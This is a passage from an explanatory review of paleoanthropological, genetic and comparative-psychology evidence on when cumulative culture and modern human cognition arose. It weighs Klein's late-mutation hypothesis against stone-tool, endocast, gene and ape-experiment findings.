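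A more basic objection to using complexity is that accumulated knowledge can make a task simpler, as when travelers over several generations find a shorter route. A count of steps would miss that kind of progress. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that evidence of inventors building on earlier inventions does not show that the inventions became more complex. A long recipe is still good evidence that knowledge had accumulated, but we can't safely infer from a short one that it hadn't. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have come earlier and left no trace.

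Other finds support a date in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture there, citing late Acheulean tools and the practice of fixing stone points to wooden shafts, which is very hard to learn by watching. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes handaxes from Jaljulia in Israel from which someone later struck a carefully chosen flake. The toolmaker had combined two methods, as one would expect if people were building on older techniques. Key dates barbed bone points to 800,000 years ago, somewhat before stone tools passed the threshold.

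### Neanderthals and the date of the split

Paige and Perreault suggest that knowledge may have begun to accumulate before the ancestors of Neanderthals and of living humans separated. ScienceAlert quotes them as calling this accumulation possibly "a shared derived feature of both lineages", meaning one inherited from a common ancestor. The tools support this, since Neanderthals used sequences of nine to 13 steps, well above the baselines, and Paige found no qualitative difference between the two species in complexity or variety during the Pleistocene.

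The dates are less helpful. The younger of the two genetic ranges for the split includes 600,000 years ago, so the split could have come before or after the threshold. The older range, which Reich uses, would put the split before the threshold. In that case, either the common ancestor was already accumulating knowledge before this became visible in stone tools, the two lines began accumulating it separately, or one learned from the other. The shared ancestor is the simplest explanation, but nobody has yet found the tools that would confirm it.

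### Which skills needed a teacher

In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Ivan Colagè and Francesco d'Errico approached the dating by assessing what kind of transmission each of 103 cultural traits that appeared during the Old Stone Age would need to survive from one generation to the next. They considered how close the learner had to be to the expert, how often and in what order lessons had to come, and whether people learned from parents, other adults or one another.

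They define teaching as anything an expert does that helps someone else learn. A toolmaker teaches in a minimal sense by letting a child meddle with her work. She does more if she hands over a spare stone for practice, points to the right edge, or shows approval when a blow goes well. The most demanding form is overt explanation, in which she intends to convey something and the child understands that she does. Gestures can be enough for this, though speech makes it much easier.

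Colagè and d'Errico conclude that people could explain things to one another effectively, perhaps by combining gestures with words, at least 600,000 years ago. They place the turning point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, a period that includes the earliest well-dated beads. The earlier date matches Paige and Perreault's, which provides some support, but the two results are not fully independent because both depend on the same surviving objects and treat difficult techniques as signs of richer transmission.

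Such scores are more trustworthy when they record what a toolmaker did than when they judge what a learner needed. Flakes usually show whether a toolmaker trimmed the striking surface, and Paige and Perreault wrote a codebook specifying what evidence was enough for each technique, so that another archaeologist could repeat the work. Deciding whether a technique needed explanation requires a judgment about learners who died long ago. Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that they are not native practitioners of these crafts and that their sense of what is difficult reflects the world they live in. A technique that seems hard to them may be easy for someone who has handled stone since infancy.

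Living societies also give reason for caution. According to the paper itself, formal, explicit teaching may be rare or absent in some traditional communities, and children there still learn demanding skills by joining in. If people with full language often pass on crafts without explaining them, the difficulty of a craft does not establish that its makers explained it. Experts are more likely to be right about which skills are harder to pass on (hafting compared with simple flaking, for instance) than about when watching stops being enough. The claim about modern language is the least secure because it also requires inferring a kind of grammar from a way of teaching. Laboratory experiments on teaching can test some of these judgments, but only with modern learners.

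### The handaxe that hardly changed

The Acheulean handaxe is hard to fit into any history of accumulating knowledge because its basic design stayed the same for roughly a hundred thousand generations. It is a stone block or large flake, worked on both faces around a long axis and usually pointed or oval. *The acheulean handaxe* (Corbey, Jagich and colleagues, 2016) dates the oldest to about 1.76 million years ago and the youngest to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found several hundred thousand handaxes, from England to South Africa and China.

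Most archaeologists assume that people learned to make handaxes from one another. But when small, isolated groups learn by copying, their traditions normally drift apart, as dialects do, and Richerson and Boyd have suggested that genes may explain why handaxes stayed so similar. Corbey and colleagues build on this idea, proposing that the form was at least partly under genetic control, which leaves room for learning. They compare handaxe-making to complex bird behaviors that have a large genetic component. Many young birds, for example, can build a recognizable version of their species' nest without having watched another bird do it.

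Their best argument is about copying errors. In experiments, people who copy an object get its size wrong by 3 to 5 percent because the eye cannot detect smaller differences, and the errors add up when others copy the copies. Suppose a handaxe is 13 centimeters long and each copy has a random error of about 3 percent, making it longer or shorter. After 1,000 copies, a typical line of descent would have reached either 34 centimeters or 5. A study that Corbey and colleagues cite found that real handaxes vary less in size than copying errors would produce.

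This rules out blind copying, but it does not show that genes played a role. A 34-centimeter handaxe is awkward to carry and a 5-centimeter one is useless for butchering an elephant, so users would notice and correct the worst errors. If each toolmaker corrected only a tenth of the inherited deviation, the typical spread in the same example would level off at about 7 percent. Corbey and colleagues respond to the argument from function by saying that copying errors are inevitable. That is true, but errors need not accumulate when a tool has to work. A toolmaker who has seen dozens of handaxes can also limit errors by aiming for the average.

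Handaxes were also less uniform than their reputation suggests. They generally became smaller, thinner and more standardized over time, and some archaeologists think the single name covers several different kinds of tool. Key suggests that the stability of early toolmaking may reflect effective social transmission. This is possible because accurate transmission only preserves what people already know, so a group can copy a technique perfectly for half a million years without accumulating knowledge if nobody improves it.

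Toolmakers may also have rediscovered much of the design, since random flaking sometimes yields stones worked on both faces. The same uncertainty applies to older tools. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African Oldowan large enough to suggest that people ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. That record could result from an unbroken tradition or from a skill simple enough for people to reinvent whenever they needed a sharp edge.

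Whether handaxe-making was learned socially or guided by genes changes the estimated start of cumulative culture by about a million years. If people learned it socially and had developed it by improving on Oldowan methods, accumulation could have begun by 1.76 million years ago. If genes guided the shape, the improvement from Oldowan core to handaxe was partly biological evolution, and the handaxe is not good evidence of accumulated knowledge. The earliest secure evidence would then be the longer toolmaking procedures of the last 600,000 years. Paige and Perreault's date does not depend on the answer, because tools of the handaxe period barely exceed the baselines in their study either way.

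### An early start and a late acceleration

Even the later date is about 300,000 years before the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* and 550,000 years before the mutation that Klein proposed. A mutation 50,000 years ago might have sped up accumulation, but it could not have started it. Having cumulative culture does not by itself explain the later acceleration either, since people had it for hundreds of thousands of years without farming, writing or spreading across the world.

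The "rapid" rise after 600,000 years ago was rapid only compared with what came before. The longest known toolmaking sequence grew from four steps to seven in 1.2 million years, or one extra step every 400,000 years. It then grew from seven to 18, or about one every 55,000 years. Stone tools understate later progress, because the count is limited to a list of 33 techniques and people eventually began inventing with other materials. But the slow pace before 50,000 years ago is hard to reconcile with the idea that culture takes off as soon as it starts to accumulate.

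One possible answer is that accumulation speeds itself up. Paige emphasizes that people make new techniques by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. On this account, a late surge after a long, slow beginning needs no new cause, provided that groups keep what they learn. In the African record, crafts vanished and returned, which suggests that groups often lost what they had learned. Larger populations, better language or a gradual change in the brain could each have helped them keep more of it.

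Hand anatomy may also have limited toolmaking. Key notes that preparing a striking surface, which toolmakers began to do about 500,000 years ago, takes more manual force than any earlier way of handling a core, and may have required hands much like those of living people. Some of the extra steps could therefore reflect anatomy rather than intelligence or inherited knowledge.

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and their toolmaking took about as many steps, yet they never spread across the world as *Homo sapiens* did. If a change in the brain first allowed knowledge to accumulate, the best place to look for it is in the ancestors both species shared, and whatever later set *Homo sapiens* apart needs a separate explanation.

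## Skulls and genes: did the brain change at the right time?

Brain tissue rots, so nobody can examine the brain of a person who lived 50,000 years ago. But researchers can measure the inside of fossil skulls, and for about fifteen years they have also been able to compare the DNA of living people with that of Neanderthals. Both methods can help test Richard Klein's mutation hypothesis, which is easier to refute than most cognitive explanations because it specifies a cause and a date.

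### Klein's mutation

Klein proposes that a chance mutation between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago reorganized the brain without enlarging it. According to Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), he thinks it arose in a small population in East Africa. In a large population, even a useful mutation can disappear among the many people who lack it. The change may have produced modern speech, which Klein values because it lets people work through complicated situations in their minds as well as talk to each other.

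Klein's evidence comes mainly from comparing earlier and later people. Hunter-gatherers who camped in caves on the South African coast between 120,000 and 60,000 years ago had brains as big as ours. But they did not fish, build durable shelters, or hunt buffalo except on rare occasions, preferring the more docile eland. People who lived in the same caves 20,000 years ago did all three. Klein sees a similar contrast between two migrations. *Homo sapiens* entered the Middle East about 100,000 years ago and retreated when the climate turned cold, whereas the people who reached Europe about 40,000 years ago stayed and replaced the Neanderthals. The bodies of *Homo sapiens* had hardly changed between the two migrations, so Klein looks for the cause in the organization of the brain.

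Klein also finds the alternatives weak. If population growth set off the change, something must explain why populations grew then. He argues that most African populations were shrinking because of a drought that lasted from about 60,000 to 30,000 years ago.

Klein conceded in 2002 that his proposal "isn't testable" at present, since fossils do not record the details of brain structure or the beginning of speech. But he accepted that numerous modern artifacts indisputably much older than 45,000 years could refute it, as could signs of a sudden demographic shift large enough to explain the new behavior. Archaeologists have come close to meeting the first condition. In 2002 the oldest known jewelry was eggshell beads about 40,000 years old, and Klein could dismiss the few older artifacts of other kinds as perhaps the work of "an occasional premodern Leonardo". Excavators have since found shell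 beads more than three times as old as the eggshell ones, which a later mutation cannot explain, though ornaments of that age are still rare.

### Brain size

The brain reached its modern volume long before Klein's date. The table gives volumes of the cavity inside the skull that Ian Tattersall and two colleagues collected in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. For comparison, living chimpanzees average 405 millilitres.

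| Species | Average (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, over 3 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* in Europe and Africa | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
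| Living *Homo sapiens* | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

The average Neanderthal braincase volume is about 6 percent below that of early *Homo sapiens* and about 6 percent above that of living people. The ranges overlap so much that we can conclude little from these gaps. Measurement error can also be larger than the gaps. For one skull from Java, a cast of the inside of the braincase gave 870 millilitres and a digital scan gave 959.

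The two bottom rows show that average brain size fell by about 11 percent over the period in which people invented farming, writing and industry. This is evidence against equating a bigger brain with better technology, though smaller bodies may account for part of the fall.

Brain volume is a poor guide to intelligence among other animals too. Researchers often correct for body size by dividing an animal's brain size by the size expected for its weight. In *From fossils to mind* (2023), de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues point out that an extinct dwarf elephant from Sicily scores between 5 and 7 on this measure, while some members of our genus score about 5. If the brain improved late in human evolution, the improvement must have been in its organization, as Klein supposes.

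### A rounder skull

The best fossil evidence about brain organization comes from endocasts, casts of the inside of a skull. A growing brain presses against the bone around it, so the cast records the brain's outer shape and some of its folds. Researchers now usually make endocasts digitally from CT scans. The surface is smooth and has few points that an anatomist can match from one skull to the next. Simon Neubauer solves this problem by placing hundreds of measurement points at corresponding positions on every cast, as he explains in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*. A computer can then scale the casts to the same size and line them up, so that only differences in shape remain.

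Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, applied this method to 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. The oldest skulls, from Jebel Irhoud, held brains of about 1,400 millilitres but were long and low, like those of Neanderthals. Later skulls were rounder, and only those less than 35,000 years old were as round as the skulls of living people. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), the shape changed most in the parietal region, at the top and back of the head, and the cerebellum, low down at the back, which both came to bulge outward. Neubauer's team concluded that brain shape changed gradually and reached its modern form between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

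That interval includes Klein's date, but the sample cannot show whether the shape changed then. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) reports that four of the skulls are 120,000 to 115,000 years old and the next youngest is about 36,000, which leaves a gap of nearly 80,000 years. The shape could have changed steadily over that gap or within a few thousand years at any point in it.

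Meneganzin, Pievani and Manzi (2022), in *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens*, proposed that the skull's round shape evolved quickly rather than gradually, in a single isolated African population, since new species often arise in small groups that have lost contact with their relatives.

Part of this disagreement is about how round a skull must be to count as globular. Skhul 5, a skull from Israel, is between 100,000 and 130,000 years old. Meneganzin and colleagues describe its braincase as globular, whereas Neubauer says that the Skhul fossils had not yet reached the modern shape. Neither description gives Klein much support. If Skhul 5 is globular, the shape is at least twice as old as Klein's mutation, and if it is not quite globular, it looks like an intermediate form, which suggests a more gradual change.

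### The face as an alternative cause

The skull may have become rounder because the face shrank, rather than because the brain changed, since a large face and jaw can alter the shape of the braincase behind them. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, tested this possibility by comparing children with adults. The human brain almost stops growing at about five or six, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If the brain itself had changed, the skulls of ancient children should already differ from those of living children, whereas a difference caused by the face should appear mainly later, as the face grows.

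Zollikofer and colleagues digitally restored the skulls of a child and an adult from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, and added younger fossils from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel. The endocasts of the ancient children did not differ significantly from those of living children, but those of the ancient adults did differ from those of living adults. Across the whole sample, which also included older species, the size of the braincase relative to the face accounted for 46 percent of the variation in endocast shape. They conclude that the human brain has not changed substantially for at least 160,000 years.

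Neubauer had already rejected the idea that changes in the face explain the rounder braincase, because modern faces appeared long before round braincases. Zollikofer and colleagues found that over the last 160,000 years the face shrank a great deal but changed only moderately in shape. The two findings are compatible, because a face can look modern and still be large enough to affect the braincase.

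The study's conclusion depends on only three ancient children, whose endocasts lie near the edge of the range for living children. A test on so few skulls could easily miss a modest difference. The adults from Herto and Qafzeh also remained outside the modern range after the team corrected for relative face size, so something else must have contributed to their shape. The study still removes the main reason for believing in a late change, because it offers a plausible cause of rounder skulls that is unrelated to thinking.

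### What shape can show about thought

Even if the brain did become rounder, we could infer little from that about what its owners could do. An endocast does not preserve the connections between nerve cells. The two bulges may not be improvements, although *The shape of the human language-ready brain*, for example, ties the round shape to language. The parietal lobe contributes to attention, planning and tool use, and the cerebellum to coordination, language and social understanding, but each region does many jobs and can change shape without getting better at any of them. Neubauer himself grants that the functions need not have changed with the shape.

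He has a better argument from infancy. Babies are born with fairly long skulls, which become round within a few months, while the brain is forming many of its connections. A new adult shape might therefore be a by-product of a new pattern of early brain growth, and such a change could well affect thought. The Herto child counts against a late date for this change, but Neanderthal children had clearly different skulls early in life. A new pattern of brain growth may thus separate *Homo sapiens* from Neanderthals, but it would have to be at least 160,000 years old.

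Living people provide some evidence that roundness and brain growth have a common genetic basis. *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals interbred, and people with ancestry from outside Africa still carry fragments of Neanderthal DNA. Geneticists discovered this after Klein said in 2002 that nobody alive carried Neanderthal genes. Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019), in *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, linked some of these fragments to differences in roundness. The same fragments affect the activity of genes involved in producing nerve cells and in wrapping nerve fibers in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. These findings don't show that people with rounder heads think better.

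### FOXP2 and the sweep that disappeared

For a time, the gene FOXP2 seemed to support Klein's argument. Geneticists discovered it in a family with severe speech and language disorders. People with a damaged copy struggle with language but usually score in the normal range on nonverbal tests. Klein cited the gene against critics who doubted that a tiny genetic change could greatly alter behavior.

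According to Scientific American's *Genome Study Upends Understanding of How Language Evolved*, a team reported in 2002 that humans have two changes in FOXP2 that no other primate has, and that the gene showed signs of a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years. In a selective sweep, a mutation is so useful that it spreads through a population in relatively few generations. The DNA on either side of it spreads too, because there has been little time for it to mix with other versions. Researchers can therefore recognize a recent sweep by unusually low variation around a gene.

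The first difficulty was that Neanderthal DNA contained the same two changes. The simplest explanation is that both species inherited them from a common ancestor who lived more than half a million years ago. In that case, the changes may have helped humans to speak, but they cannot explain a difference between the two species.

In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and their colleagues examined the whole gene in a larger and more varied group of people than the original study had used. They found no sign of a sweep among Africans or non-Africans when they analyzed the two separately. The original team had studied only a small part of the gene in about 20 people, mostly of Eurasian descent, according to Nikos-Rose in *Study Challenges Role of Speech Gene in Evolution of Human Language*. That team had also pooled populations with different histories, which probably created a false signal.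 Wolfgang Enard, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, accepted the correction.

FOXP2 still matters for speech, and it may have mattered in evolution. Song, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, note that it lies in a large stretch of chromosome 7 where living people show no trace of Neanderthal DNA. Natural selection may have removed the Neanderthal versions because the human ones worked better. The stretch is too large to tell which part was important. The two famous changes to FOXP2 cannot be the reason, because Neanderthals had them too.

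### TKTL1 and NOVA1 in the laboratory

Researchers can also start with proteins that differ between living people and Neanderthals, rather than with a medical disorder, and test what the difference does. Many of these experiments use brain organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue grown from stem cells.

TKTL1 is the most striking case. At one position, the Neanderthal protein has the amino acid lysine and the modern one has arginine (Robitzski, *Mutation Linked to Difference Between Human and Neanderthal Brains*). In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues compared the two versions in mice, ferrets and organoids. The modern version led to more of the cells that give rise to neurons in the outer layer of the brain, and so more neurons. When the team disrupted the gene in human fetal brain tissue, the number of these cells fell. They suggested that the modern version had helped enlarge the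 frontal lobe, which is important for planning and self-control.

NOVA1 helps control how cells cut and rejoin the messages they copy from genes. Its protein differs at one position between living people and both Neanderthals and Denisovans. CARTA's *Neanderthalizing brain organoids* (2026), a summary of a research talk, reports that when scientists put the archaic version back into human stem cells, the brain organoids grown from them matured faster, had more complex surfaces and differed in their electrical activity. Song and colleagues report that mice with the human version make different calls from ordinary mice.

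The talk also included a possible reason why the modern version of NOVA1 spread. Fossil teeth show that hominins were exposed to lead over two million years, and in organoids with the archaic version, lead disrupted the activity of FOXP2. The modern version might therefore have protected language development from lead poisoning. The idea is ingenious but depends on a long chain of inference from organoids to language.

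Organoids reproduce only the early stages of brain growth and lack some of the cell types of a real brain, and a human gene may behave abnormally in a mouse. Even a real effect on growth would be hard to interpret. Human neurons keep maturing into a person's twenties, so faster maturation might shorten the period in which the brain learns most easily. But Song and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether this timing differed between Neanderthals and modern humans. The experiments also do not date the mutations, either of which could have occurred soon after the split from Neanderthals, hundreds of thousands of years before Klein's revolution.

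### Living people with archaic variants

A few living people have the archaic version of a gene that nearly everyone else has in the modern form, so researchers can study what that version does in a complete human being. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, searched for such people in the UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers. They checked the exomes (the parts of the genome that code for proteins) of about 455,000 people at 37 positions where geneticists had believed that all living humans differed from Neanderthals.

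Researchers found 103 people with an archaic variant, spread over 17 of the 37 positions where all living humans were thought to share a newer one. Nearly half of the changes were therefore not universal. People of African and East Asian ancestry make up about 1.5 percent of the database, yet each group contributed nearly as many carriers as the Europeans did. Earlier lists of universal changes had relied too heavily on European genomes. The carriers may have inherited very old variants that never died out, or their ancestors may have regained them through interbreeding or a new mutation.

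The team looked more closely at SSH2, a gene that may affect how nerve cells grow. They compared 19 unrelated carriers with 39,501 similar people who had only the modern version, and saw no clear difference in health, education or a range of psychological traits. All 19 also had one modern copy of the gene, which might have been enough to prevent any effect.

TKTL1 provides a harder test. It was not among the 37 positions because geneticists already knew that a few people carry its archaic version, so the team counted its 62 carriers separately. The gene is on the X chromosome, and men have only one X, so the 16 male carriers had no modern version. If the laboratory results applied directly to people, these men's frontal lobes should have been noticeably smaller. The brain scans showed no obvious difference, and many of the carriers had university degrees. The journal version by Molz, Lana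 Alberro and colleagues (2025) reports the same findings.

Only five unrelated carriers of archaic TKTL1 had brain scans, and only 30 were included in the comparison of education. The "more than 44 percent" of male carriers with degrees were four men out of nine. By a standard rule of thumb, a sample of five can reliably reveal only a shift of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, equivalent to about nine centimeters in men's height. The study therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely but cannot exclude a moderate one. Educational qualifications are also a crude measure of thinking, and the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Biobanking Opens New Windows Into Human Evolution* (2025) notes that many biobanks contain no data on language skills.

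The most important limitation is that each person had an archaic variant in an otherwise modern genome. Perhaps no single variant matters much, but dozens of them together do. Height works this way: thousands of variants each make a tiny difference, so one "short" variant does not make a person visibly short. Molz and colleagues therefore recommend studying groups of variants. They also tested only changes to proteins, while Song and colleagues cite studies of several vertebrates suggesting that more than 80 percent of adaptive changes affect the DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

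Given these limitations, a cognitive change that depended on many genes could still have happened. The limitations are a much weaker defense of Klein's hypothesis, which requires one mutation with a very large effect. Simon Fisher, who worked on the 2002 FOXP2 paper and was senior author on the Biobank study, now doubts that any single genetic change of this kind explains what is distinctive about *Homo sapiens*.

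### How a late mutation could have reached everyone

Another argument against Klein is that some living populations began to separate long before 50,000 years ago. Geneticists generally estimate that the ancestors of the Khoe-San peoples of southern Africa began to diverge from other people's ancestors well over 100,000 years ago, and some estimates exceed 200,000. Yet children from every population learn language, make art and master any technology they grow up with. If these abilities depended on a mutation in East Africa 50,000 years ago, it would have had to spread later to populations that had already begun to separate. It is simpler to suppose that the abilities arose before the first of these separations and that everyone inherited them.

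The dates of these separations are uncertain, partly because populations rarely split cleanly. Meneganzin and colleagues also warn against inferring population history from a single piece of DNA. All living people inherited their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, from a woman who lived roughly 120,000 to 200,000 years ago. She is the last common ancestor for that one piece of DNA, and the date when she lived doesn't show when populations separated.

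Klein's defenders can reply that the scattered populations of early *Homo sapiens* still sometimes met and exchanged genes, and that a useful mutation can spread with little contact. Suppose each copy raises a person's number of surviving children by 5 percent. By standard population genetics, a single new copy then has about a 10 percent chance of escaping early loss, so 30 migrants with one copy each would almost certainly establish the mutation. In a population of 10,000, it would then reach nearly everyone in about 400 generations, or some 12,000 years. With an advantage of only 1 percent, this would take about 57,000 years, so a mutation that arose 50,000 years ago would not yet have reached nearly everyone.

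Gene flow could therefore have carried Klein's mutation to everyone, but only if its advantage was large and contact continued. A mutation favored so strongly and so recently should have left clear signs of a selective sweep in genomes worldwide. FOXP2 was the best-known candidate. According to Song and colleagues, researchers still cannot say definitively which of the changes that separate modern from archaic humans were favored by selection and also affected the brain.

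Tattersall's team suggests another way that thinking could have changed late. They propose that people already had brains capable of symbolic thought and began to think symbolically when somebody invented language. An invention can pass from one population to another through learning, so it needs no selective sweep and leaves no trace in DNA. But on this account the decisive step was something people learned from one another, not a change in the brain.

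### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Human brains may also have kept evolving after the jump was well under way. Geneticists can now study this directly by measuring how common a genetic variant was among people buried in different periods. Song and colleagues describe an analysis that drew on a collection of more than 10,000 ancient genomes and found 347 places in the genome where natural selection had acted on Europeans during the last 10,000 years. The strongest selection was on immunity. No single variant affecting cognition was under strong selection, but variants that raise scores on measures of cognitive performance became slightly more common as a group. Variants that increase the risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder became rarer.

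This kind of study can show that certain variants spread faster than chance would allow, but not that ancient people became more intelligent. Researchers estimate each variant's effect from people living today, in societies with schools and written tests, and the same variant might have had a different effect on a Bronze Age farmer. Many variants also affect several traits, so selection may have favored some for reasons unrelated to thinking. The results cover only Europe and begin about 40,000 years after the mutation Klein proposed. Song and colleagues think ancient DNA could extend such studies back 50,000 years, so researchers could search more directly for selection on the brain around the time of that mutation.

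## Experiments with apes, other animals, children and adults

Experimenters can give living apes and people the same problem and watch them learn, which archaeologists cannot do with the makers of the tools they find. If humans differ from other apes mainly in reasoning, children should do better than apes both on puzzles about objects and on tasks that involve other individuals. If humans are mainly better at learning from others, children should do better only on the social tasks.

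### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each child and ape did the same 16 tasks over several days. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantity and cause, and the social ones with communication, copying and understanding what others see or want. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on some of the tasks.

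| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a hidden reward after it changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Telling a useful tool from a useless one | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Using a stick to get a reward that is out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
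| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans are not simply more intelligent than apes generally. They propose that humans evolved special abilities for communicating with others and learning from them, and that children use these abilities to learn the rest of what their group knows.

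The children and chimpanzees were equal on the physical tasks only on average. On the three tasks about causes that required a judgment before acting, the children averaged 80 percent and the chimpanzees 63. The fourth causal task gave each participant one chance to reach a reward with a stick, and the chimpanzees did so much better on it that they erased the children's lead overall. The team acknowledges that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, which would be a difference in reasoning.

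The social average also depends heavily on one task. Without the three trials in which participants could copy a solution, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

A human ran every test, which could have favored the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these social tasks found no significant effect of using a human rather than an ape as the partner, and that the children were shyer than the apes in the test room. The children's age is a harder problem. Human reasoning keeps developing long after age two and a half, and older children will outperform any chimpanzee on physical problems. This could be because they have learned from others, as the hypothesis predicts, or because their brains have matured, and testing children at only one age cannot separate these causes.

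### A puzzle box with three stages

Cumulative culture requires people to build on the solutions they copy. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes a puzzle box designed to study this. Animals got carrot by sliding a door. Pressing a button let the door slide further to release apple, and turning a dial then gave access to grapes. Children got increasingly attractive stickers instead. The team gave the box to whole groups so that one member's discovery could spread to the others.

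| Participants | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees in four groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| One group of about 20 capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 35 children aged three and four, in eight groups | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |

The team also trained one female in each of four more groups of chimpanzees to complete all three stages, then returned her to her group. Having an expert among them did not help the other chimpanzees much.

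The children treated the box as a shared task. They instructed one another 23 times, always in words ("push that button there"), and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what they saw. Seven of the eight children who never got past the start had no such help. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture needs teaching, imitation and a willingness to help others.

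They also ruled out several explanations unrelated to copying or teaching, namely that chimpanzees failed because others stole their food, because they ignored low-ranking inventors or because they were content with carrot. High-ranking chimpanzees also did not monopolize the box. This is some evidence against Migliano and Vinicius, who argue that chimpanzees can imitate but rarely get close enough to a skilled adult, because dominant animals do not tolerate them. However, an experiment with a box in a captive group is a poor test of how often wild chimpanzees can watch skilled adults over a lifetime. Migliano and Vinicius cite an estimate that a male chimpanzee can watch about 20 other adult males use tools during his life, whereas a male hunter-gatherer can watch more than 300.

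The link between help and success among the children is only a correlation. Once one child in a group has solved the last stage, the others can copy that child, who can also instruct them and give them stickers. A group with one good puzzle-solver would therefore show more of every kind of help, even if the help made little difference.

A follow-up study, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), added the missing comparison by giving the box to children on their own. Some still reached the last stage, so help from others was not essential. Part of the children's advantage over chimpanzees may therefore have come from being better at solving problems alone. The study also points out that the box tests cumulative culture if the term means a process in which each step builds on the last, but not if the result has to be something that nobody could invent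 alone.

The chimpanzees' failure is also hard to generalize. Victoria Horner, who studies chimpanzee behavior, said in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that chimpanzees can imitate and help one another and may sometimes teach. She thinks cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, if they have it at all, but that the experiment does not show that chimpanzees lack it entirely.

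### Skills that animals learned but did not invent

Some researchers argue that chimpanzee traditions don't depend on copying techniques. They propose that each species has a "zone of latent solutions", the range of skills that its members can invent individually when conditions are right. On this view, a young chimpanzee that sees others at a termite mound learns that the place is worth exploring, and then works out for itself how to fish for termites. Termite fishing spreads through the whole group this way. If this is right, chimpanzee culture can never get beyond what one chimpanzee could invent.

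The best evidence for this view comes from captive apes that reinvented skills such as nut cracking without having seen them done. But none of the wild chimpanzees from a community that did not crack nuts learned to do it in more than a year, even though researchers gave them everything they needed, including nuts that were already open. Critics of that study replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts.

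van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tried to settle the matter with a box that dispensed peanuts. They installed one in each of two large groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, keep it open while inserting the ball, and push it shut. For three months the 66 chimpanzees had free access to the boxes and about 75 balls. They tried hard and once in each group broke off the lid, but none of them worked the drawer. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her.

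Within two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees had learned the technique. By the most cautious estimate, a chimpanzee that had watched ten successes learned at more than five times the rate of one that had watched none. Even so, they learned slowly. One female, Rachel, learned after nine observations, but another, Renate, watched 406 successful attempts and never learned it.

The two phases differed in more than the presence of an expert. During the demonstrations, the box was attached to the mesh of the indoor building and a person stood by to supply the peanuts. This may have made the box more interesting, which could explain why more chimpanzees approached it, but it does not easily explain why those that had watched more solutions did better once they were working on it. The boxes had also stayed in the enclosures for another eight months before the demonstrations began. The researchers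 did not monitor that period directly, but caretakers who occasionally checked the boxes never found a ball inside, which suggests that no chimpanzee had solved them.

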